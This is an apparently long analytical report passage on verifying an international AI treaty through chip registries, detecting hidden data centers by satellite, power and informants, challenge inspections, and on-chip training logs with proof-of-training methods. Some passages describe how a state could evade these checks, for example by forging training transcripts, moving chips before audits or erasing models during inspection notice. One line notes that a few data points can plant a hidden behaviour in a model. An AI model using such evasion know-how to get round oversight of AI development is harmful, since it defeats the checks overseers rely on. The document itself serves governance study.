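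On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software uses server data and signal delays, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the chips in Epoch's count. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

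The law on tracking chips is a little behind the products that do it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and signals from the chips. These differ greatly in strength, since an attestation is only the company's word.

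*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose the method and allows up to a year after enactment before the requirement applies. It also refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies to any treaty that relies on spot inspections. The quoted requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips that never leave the United States. The MIRI register would include those chips if they were in covered clusters.

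By July, Congress was moving to add the Act and two other chip export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures, but Congress still had to release and pass the defence package. Faisal says the agreed measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final law may not require chips to report their location.

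People still dispute whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before any law requires the technology, even though nobody might deploy it at that scale without such a law.

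For chips whose owners cooperate, the supporters seem to have the better case, since NVIDIA is about to require something similar of its own customers. But a treaty also has to work against a government that wants to falsify the result and has the engineers to do it. Prototypes and commercial tools are weak evidence that verification would work against such a government. The verifier would also have to trust the signal's maker, and China has little reason to accept NVIDIA's software as proof of where American chips are. Shavit proposes publishing the designs of the security hardware so that rival states can look for back doors themselves.

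Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may turn to suppliers outside the United States. The tracking would then cover fewer chips. A treaty that tracked every party's chips, including Chinese ones, would mostly remove the incentive to switch suppliers, which an American law on its own cannot do.

### The events that create an entry

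In all these designs, a chip's record begins or changes only when someone makes, sells, moves or destroys the chip. Replacing the owner's model with a stolen one therefore changes neither the record nor the result of a location check.

Shavit acknowledges that people can copy a trained model's weights undetectably, and excludes the spread of dangerous models from the proposal's scope. A chip registry has no field for models, so any evidence that a party has acquired one would have to come from what that party's chips compute.

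## Gathering chips into declared sites and looking for hidden ones

A registry entry gives a verifier the chips' address. Under the MIRI draft, a party must also keep those chips where inspectors can reach them in person, and the verifier must look for chips elsewhere.

### Why chips have to be gathered

Scher and colleagues accept that remote monitoring may one day make gathering chips unnecessary, but the chips now in use have too many security weaknesses to rely on it. An owner could bypass the monitoring or decline the firmware update that installs it. On-chip mechanisms that could withstand attack by a state are still years away, though Scher and colleagues hope engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if the chips were already being tracked under the treaty. They think that until then the only feasible choices are to gather the chips into monitored sites or destroy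 them.

Gathering the chips also makes them easier to disable. If a government openly broke the treaty to train a forbidden model, other parties could watch a limited number of large sites, and as a last resort shut them down, much more easily than thousands of small ones. Destroying the chips instead of keeping them would give the other parties more time, perhaps a decade or more, because the government would first have to rebuild its chip industry. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's models, and they admit they may not have struck the best balance.

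### From declaration to power-off

Owners must first report any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to their own government. The government compares these reports with sales records and shares the results with the treaty's technical body. On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Smaller clusters follow on the timetable below. The last column uses the draft's assumption that each chip reaches half of its peak 8-bit performance.

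| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring in place by | Time such a cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours or less |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days or less |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days or less |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | Two years or less |

The order makes sense because the largest clusters are the easiest to find and could break the training ban soonest. But the timetable, in an appendix, doesn't quite fit the 120 days Article V allows for bringing every covered cluster into a declared site. Two years is probably more realistic for the smallest clusters. If so, the first registers would miss some of them.

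Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, if the operators can secure them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger sites. Their owners would keep the chips and use them over a network, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move early. Parties may not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours.

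Operators then install cameras and tamper-evident seals at the site and admit inspectors, who at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nuclear inspectors already work this way on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Finding out what work the chips are doing inside a declared site is a separate problem.

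The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence data centers, since few governments would otherwise agree to include them. This concession is sensible for a treaty about training, because even automated equipment can detect a very large training run that someone is trying to disguise. It is more awkward if the treaty also has to deal with stolen models, because an intelligence service is the most likely thief and foreign inspectors would have the least access to its data center.

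If the technical body cannot determine what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on this step. They expect a party to be able to control its declared sites even if every subtler method fails, because someone can always cut the power to a whole building. A shutdown is also the most expensive form of verification, because nobody can use the chips.

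### Looking for large sites from above

None of this applies to undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls for a search to produce warning signs that are reliable and early, meaning before the offender has gained a meaningful advantage. That standard is demanding because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI training limit in little more than a day, so an early warning has to come while the party is still building the site or filling it with chips.

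Satellites can provide such a warning without permission from the state being observed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, AI data centers stand out in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A series of images also shows when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for a site in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The images and announcements did not always agree, so images are a useful check on an owner's account.

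Larger sites are easier to find, mostly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers, yet the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a small building looks unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and for 100 chips it is ordinary air conditioning. They conclude that a verifier could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them.

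The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites the whole sample contained. Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than it can. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their number rests on a single piece of open research and does not show how small a detectable site can be.

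If a party deliberately conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this range very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied it.

Outside researchers miss a good deal even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, but it looked only for large, visible ones. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's classifier worked at 10 megawatts, so finding where to look may be harder than recognising a data center in an image.

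### Following the electricity

Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers sites of only 16 H100s. Others are less optimistic. Scher and colleagues rated power monitoring as no help below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100-kilowatt load would go unnoticed among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

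Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes, so a site of this size would be hard to mistake for a household. But about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use at least as much. AI chips stand out because they run day and night, so Parshall looks at the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site full of busy chips would be close to 1.

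Very few buildings come near that. Parshall sampled 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts and found six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model designed to represent the national stock, only about 7 or 8 of 492,000 buildings exceeded 0.9. Inspectors would therefore have between a handful of buildings of this size to visit, based on the model, and about 3,700, based on the sample. The full list could be longer, because the smallest AI sites use only half as much electricity as the buildings in this comparison.

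BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has already found hidden loads this small. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in the province were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts and that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak. BC Hydro looked for the theft by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

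The method is much less effective if the chips share a meter with a far larger consumer. Inspectors would then have to visit many buildings that could plausibly house the chips. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need about 30,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency already makes.

Parshall's results apply best to a private group hiding from its own government, because the study requires the utility to hand over its data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government hiding its own site could falsify the records or build a generator. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly. A rival state could therefore use power data mainly to check that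 the other government's police are catching private offenders.

The power and satellite methods also share a weakness, because both in effect measure megawatts rather than computing capacity. According to Parshall, the newest liquid-cooled chips need roughly half as much power as H100s for the same computing capacity. A site just under a 10-megawatt floor could therefore hold nearly twice as many H100-equivalents with these chips as with H100s.

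### Paper and people

Inspectors can use sales records to trace chips instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which gives a very loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Data centers also need many other specialised parts, and Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest using the records of the firms that supply them. They still expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find.

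Technicians, builders and researchers know things that satellite images don't show. The MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. It forbids retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop a report, and requires parties to offer asylum. The nuclear safeguards system has no such protection. Scher and colleagues left out payment for reports, partly because governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is more favourable to payment and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

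Whistleblowers are most useful against a project that needs a lot of people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and the organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet. Whistleblowers are much less likely to expose an acquirer of a stolen model, which could run a few copies with a small, carefully chosen staff.

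Interviews are a more active way to use human sources. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at facilities they visit. The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, and an official from the researcher's home state could sit in to prevent misconduct. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number to interview. But a researcher on a secret state project is unlikely to reveal it with an official from that state in the room. Scher suggests more research into lie detection for such cases, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

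National intelligence agencies would do much of the searching. Under the draft, each party may use its own satellites, intercepts and other technical means, and promises not to interfere with other parties' means or deliberately conceal things from them. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and receive all the technical body's information. The IAEA has relied on similar help from member states, which passed on intelligence about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

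Intelligence agencies may find hidden chips more easily by recruiting informants or reading messages than by trying to detect signals from the chips. Most of the heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be near the site, so they can only help confirm an existing suspicion.

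### Twenty inspections a year

A party with credible information about a suspicious site can ask for a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, which at first means both the United States and China must agree. The state hosting the site then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the inspected party and the party that asked for the inspection must have approved the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

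The consensus rule is the weakest part of this procedure, because the two countries most likely to suspect each other could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, gives the inspected state no right of refusal. But Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so it is evidence that governments will accept such inspections on paper, but little evidence of how they work in practice. A veto would at least give the other side some information. If Washington blocked a visit to a building in Nevada, Beijing would have more reason to suspect that the building held undeclared chips.

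Twenty visits are enough to follow up good leads about large sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. But twenty visits are far too few to search for small sites, since there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and a hidden site might not look like a data center. Domestic inspectors would have to make Parshall's 30,000 visits a year, and a foreign rival may not trust them. MIRI's paper on distributed training proposes that the United States and China could also inspect places at random. The draft does not provide for this because it requires credible information before an inspection.

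The number 20 is a political choice. A similar choice arose in 1963, when the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity to spy. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each side's figure reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

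A day's notice would help a site hide a model more than it would help it hide chips. Moving thousands of chips out of a building past foreign observers would be difficult, but erasing a model from them takes far less than 24 hours, and inspectors would find the same racks whether or not it had been erased.

### If states cheat or stay outside

Critics of the draft often object that states will sign it and then run secret projects. In a reply, a member of MIRI's technical governance team accepts that some chips would stay hidden, and guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but is optimistic that this would not be enough for a serious secret project. The total should also shrink as hidden chips wear out and monitoring prevents the owner from replacing them, although nobody has a good estimate of how fast.

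At the speed the draft assumes, the 10,000 H100s at the low end of that range would take about 19 months to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025, while the 500,000 at the high end could do it in 12 days if they worked together. The low end is reassuring only about training. At 16 chips a copy, 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies of a one-terabyte model, and 500,000 could run about 31,000. A number of hidden chips small enough for a treaty on training to tolerate could therefore still let a state run a stolen model on a large scale.

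MIRI's reply also assumes that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any state that refused, which the author calls "verification at gunpoint". Where there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, the draft allows "protective actions" ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, usually after sanctions and other peaceful measures have failed.

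The argument is reasonable, since frightened governments have accepted extraordinary measures before. But a government that fears its rival may have a hidden project also has a reason to keep a hidden reserve of its own, especially if it doubts that a strike would come in time. And threats don't make small sites easier to find. Scher, who works on the same team, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

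The treaty gives inspectors no access to states that never join. MIRI mainly proposes denying these states chips, which a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could do because it would control nearly the whole supply chain. Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. Members would also pool their intelligence on outsiders and could take protective action if any moved towards superintelligence. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

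MIRI compares this with the treatment of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and incurred severe sanctions. The comparison also shows the limits of the approach, since North Korea still has the weapons. Scher and colleagues add India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons without signing the treaty, and consider even one such failure intolerable with superintelligence.

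Denying a state chips works best against training. MIRI says that a state with few chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. This is a good argument about commercial use, but a state that wanted one copy of a stolen model for weapons research would probably pay several times the market price to run it.

### What the search puts on record

If any of the physical methods succeeds, inspectors find a building full of undeclared chips, which is a violation whatever the chips were running. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own work in 404 Media's article, saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much. These searches would not detect a stolen model running at a declared site or on 16 undeclared chips.

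Informants and intercepted messages are the only methods in this part of the draft that could directly reveal who has acquired a stolen or transferred model. A technician may know which weights the chips loaded, and an intercepted message may mention where the weights came from. However, the draft's whistleblower article lists hidden chips, undeclared data centers, forbidden training and research, and false declarations, but not possession of somebody else's model. An informant who revealed only a theft would be sure of protection and asylum only if the stolen model posed "a serious risk of human extinction".

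## Reading training logs kept by the chips

Inspectors who have found a party's chips must still learn what the chips computed. In 2023, Shavit proposed the original plan for getting this information from the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model held in its memory, and the chip's owner would have to show how training had produced that model. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include some form of on-chip verification and four include a cryptographic proof of training. The MIRI draft includes on-chip verification but no such proof.

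### From a snapshot to a training history

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. Each chip holds a part called a shard, which can contain billions of numbers, and updates it after every training step. The chip's memory therefore always contains an up-to-date piece of the model.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) takes snapshots of this shard at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the shard to the owner's storage and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct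 a second file with the same hash. The hash ties the owner to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The firmware either stores the hash in a part of the chip that the owner cannot write to, or signs it with the chip's secret key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

The owner keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's code and settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. For every logged snapshot, the owner must give the verifier the hashes of a transcript that leads to that snapshot.

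The verifier then chooses chips at random for inspection, either in the data center or at a neutral site. Inspectors compare each chip's serial number with the registry, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its digital protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice.

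To find out whether a transcript is true, the verifier repeats parts of it, since repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training. It starts from a recorded checkpoint, feeds in the recorded data for k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the recalculated set, and ε is a small tolerance for computing noise. For a segment that leads to a logged snapshot, the owner also hands over the original shard. Its hash must match the logged one exactly, and its contents must match the recalculated weights within ε.

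Few owners would let a rival see their data and weights, so the verifier uses a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connections. The owner loads the files, the cluster checks them against the hashes and repeats the chosen segments of training, and the verifier learns only whether they passed. The cluster can then check whatever the treaty limits, such as the total number of operations or the share of training that used reinforcement learning.

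### Why a false history is hard to write

A party that broke the rules needs a transcript that describes a lawful run but ends at the weights its chips logged. A run invented from scratch would almost certainly end at different weights, because even if each weight could take only two values, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards.

Altering the true transcript is a more promising way to cheat, and Shavit suggests several defences. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. The verifier can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short number, called a seed, which lets the verifier regenerate them. Owners could also log a hash of their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. This is difficult with some kinds of reinforcement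 learning, because the training data does not exist until the run begins. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it.

Nobody has proved that these defences are enough. Repeating segments is an idea from Proof of Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs. Other researchers later found ways to fool its checks. A treaty verifier has a harder task. The forger Jia considers has someone else's finished weights and training data but doesn't know the order in which the model received the data. A state that broke a training rule has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than it used on the training. Shavit therefore judges a protocol by how much computing the verifier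 needs and how much a successful forger would need. Shavit leaves it to future work to find a protocol that requires little computing from the verifier and provably requires a lot from a forger.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Suppose a party has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for one job. A randomly chosen chip has a 90% chance of not having been used, so the chance that none of 44 randomly chosen chips was used is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. Inspectors who check 44 chips at random therefore have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that was used for the job.

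A job on 16 chips is far harder to find. If inspectors check 25,000 chips, a quarter of the total, each of the 16 has a 75% chance of going unchecked, so the chance of missing all 16 is 0.75¹⁶, again about 1%.

| Chips in the job | Share of 100,000 chips | Inspections for a 99% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 460 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 4,500 |
| 16 | 0.016% | About 25,000 |

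Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, searching for the 10,000-chip job would take one inspector a little over two weeks, while searching for the 16-chip job would take 25 inspectors a year.

The table assumes that every chip in the job has logged a snapshot. Shavit's formula allows for chips that have not:

s = (M ÷ T) × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fM)))

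The number of chips to inspect in each round (s) depends on the desired chance of detection (p), the share of chips in the job (q), the average number of snapshots per chip per day (f), the days between rounds (M) and the length of the run in days (T). In Shavit's example, each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average. After a month, 95% of the chips have logged at least one, so the 44 inspections become 47.

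Fast runs are harder to detect. Ten thousand H100s could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Any snapshot from those hours shows a model still within the limit, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. In the second 28 hours of such a run, only about 11% of the chips would log a snapshot, so inspectors would have to check about 415 chips instead of 44. Logging once a day would reduce this to about 65 but would mean ten times as many pauses, and the other chips in the run may have to wait during each one.

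A party gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find them. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors making about 1,200 inspections a month would have a 99% chance of finding one of those chips in that time.

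Shavit assumes the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232 inspectors would then have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. With MIRI's lower limit and Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million chips, but otherwise the same assumptions, about 4,600 inspectors would be needed. That is a large agency, but states frightened enough to sign the MIRI draft could probably afford it.

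### A list of jobs or a full transcript

Owners could also keep their own records of what their chips do. Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A low-detail registry lists each job's type (training or inference), model, project and size. A registry of training transcripts contains everything needed to repeat a run. They think owners could set up either within a year.

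The low-detail registry gives weak assurance because nobody reruns the work to check it. An owner can enter a training run as inference, or divide a forbidden run into many entries that each look legal. A cloud company might notice if one customer did this, but under a treaty the government may be behind every project on the list. The verifier could compare the entries with outside measurements such as power draw, though Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably fake those too.

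Transcripts are much harder to fake because the verifier can choose any segment and run it again. They are also much more sensitive, since a country's training code and model weights may be among its most closely guarded secrets. Both sides would therefore need a data center they trusted with the code and weights. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a way to rerun segments like this would take one to five years to develop, and a mutually trusted data center one to six.

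The low-detail registry does cover inference, and parties must enter the model's name. But a party running a stolen model could enter the name of one of its own models, and the verifier could not detect the false entry.

### What researchers have built since

The tolerance ε is necessary because ordinary training is not perfectly repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders. A repeated run therefore drifts from the original, and a forger can try to hide small changes within the tolerance.

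Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, eliminated this drift. The team, from the company Gensyn, fixed the order of the additions, the rounding and the random numbers on every type of hardware it supported, and kept the training data in the same order however many chips were in use. It then trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. The method is somewhat slower, but a verifier using it could set ε to zero. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, which approximate checks might miss.

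Repeating random segments can miss a rare change, just as random inspections can miss a small job. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore adds a quick check at every step. The software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors, hashes the much shorter result and adds the hash to a signed chain in which every record depends on the one before. It also repeats a random selection of steps in full. A secret change must either show up in the short result or alter a great many weights, and altering that many makes a full repetition more likely to expose it. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to the running time and 11% to memory use. Shavit had warned that owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, so the method may be too slow for a treaty.

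Two other systems are for commerce and science. *OVIG* (2026) is for customers who pay a provider to train a model. The provider commits to its checkpoints before it learns which segments a committee will repeat, and the customer pays only if every repeated segment passes. With *SciCheck* (2026), a second scientist trains under the same published plan to find out how much variation is normal. The log consists mainly of summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and of each update, which can be compared across models that started from different random weights. This makes them useful for spotting a corrupted run but probably much less useful for identifying a particular model.

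Verifiers can check inference in a similar way. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), operators can make most inference on NVIDIA chips exactly repeatable, without slowing it down, by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and, usually, how many requests they processed together. If an operator named the wrong model, the repeated outputs would not match the original ones.

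With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could prove mathematically that it had followed the declared training steps without revealing the data or the weights, and the verifier would not need to repeat the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes only early prototypes for training, which is much harder to prove than inference. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one update to a model with a trillion weights could take more than a day, and training involves thousands of updates or more.

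The repetition tests are encouraging, but the models were small. At two bytes per weight, a terabyte model is about 250 times the size of the largest one Liu and Sharma tested. These systems also keep their logs in software, whereas Shavit would use firmware that the chip enforces. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the records. That assumption is much safer for a research group than for a government that owns the hardware.

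### How far today's chips can be trusted

Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with software that an approved party has signed. Confidential computing lets several parties process data together without seeing each other's secrets, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to pilot private safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. NVIDIA has also used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, which Shavit cites as a precedent for controlling what chips do after they are sold.

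Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that such features would withstand an attack by a state, even on the next generation of chips. Researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times. Security experts interviewed for the paper said that chipmakers rarely ask outside laboratories to attack their products and are hard to persuade to give up speed for security. Chipmakers can correct some firmware flaws after a sale, but a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip. The paper estimates that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

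The extra circuits would take up little room. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes a design for metering a chip's work with 10,000 small security blocks, which together would occupy less than 1% of an H100. Securing them is much harder, especially if the verifier distrusts the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and comparing them with the published design. This would be slow and expensive, and the chipmaker would have to disclose a good deal of intellectual property.

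The published timetables for on-chip mechanisms are all in years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. Scher and Thiergart give roughly similar estimates of one to five years for on-chip weight logging and two to five for secure hardware that could monitor or restrict a chip's work. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still listed research on such mechanisms among the preparations for a treaty.

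There is little sign that hardware progress has sped up since then. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated both on-chip metering and proof of training as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The rating for proof of training now looks too pessimistic, because Donaghy and colleagues published a working system in September, as did Liu and Sharma. But neither system makes the chips more secure, so the rating for on-chip metering still seems right.

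A secure processor beside each AI chip, with both inside a tamper-proof case, may be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a verifier could use records from such devices to check a model's architecture or whether its developer used reinforcement learning.

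### When a chip only runs a model

A chip that runs a finished model also has weights in its memory, so firmware could log them. Whether it would depends on the design.

| Design | Record when a chip only runs a model | Training history required for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, main design | None required | No |
| Shavit, suggested extension | Snapshots at random moments | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, workload certificates | A signed certificate that can identify the model | Not explicitly, but the verifier could look for one |
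| Scher and Thiergart, low-detail registry | The owner's own entry | No |
| Scher and Thiergart, monitoring of changes in memory | Only that the weights are not changing | No |
| Liu and Sharma; *OVIG* | None, since they log training steps | No |
| *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* | The exact weights | No |

Shavit's main text requires snapshots only from training jobs. It leaves open how the firmware would distinguish these from other work, such as climate modelling, and until someone solves this, owners could keep some chips free of logging. But a footnote calls inference a particularly straightforward case, because the firmware could take snapshots of the weights in memory and the verifier could check them much as it checks training snapshots. So the plan would allow, but not require, a chip that only runs a model to log a snapshot, which would then have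 to match a transcript.

If a treaty did require training transcripts, a thief who had taken only the weights would have none to show. The thief would have to forge a training history for somebody else's finished model, which Proof of Learning was meant to prevent. A party that had also obtained the transcript, from an ally or by theft, could pass the check. An honest user of a downloaded model would usually fail it, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the full transcript.

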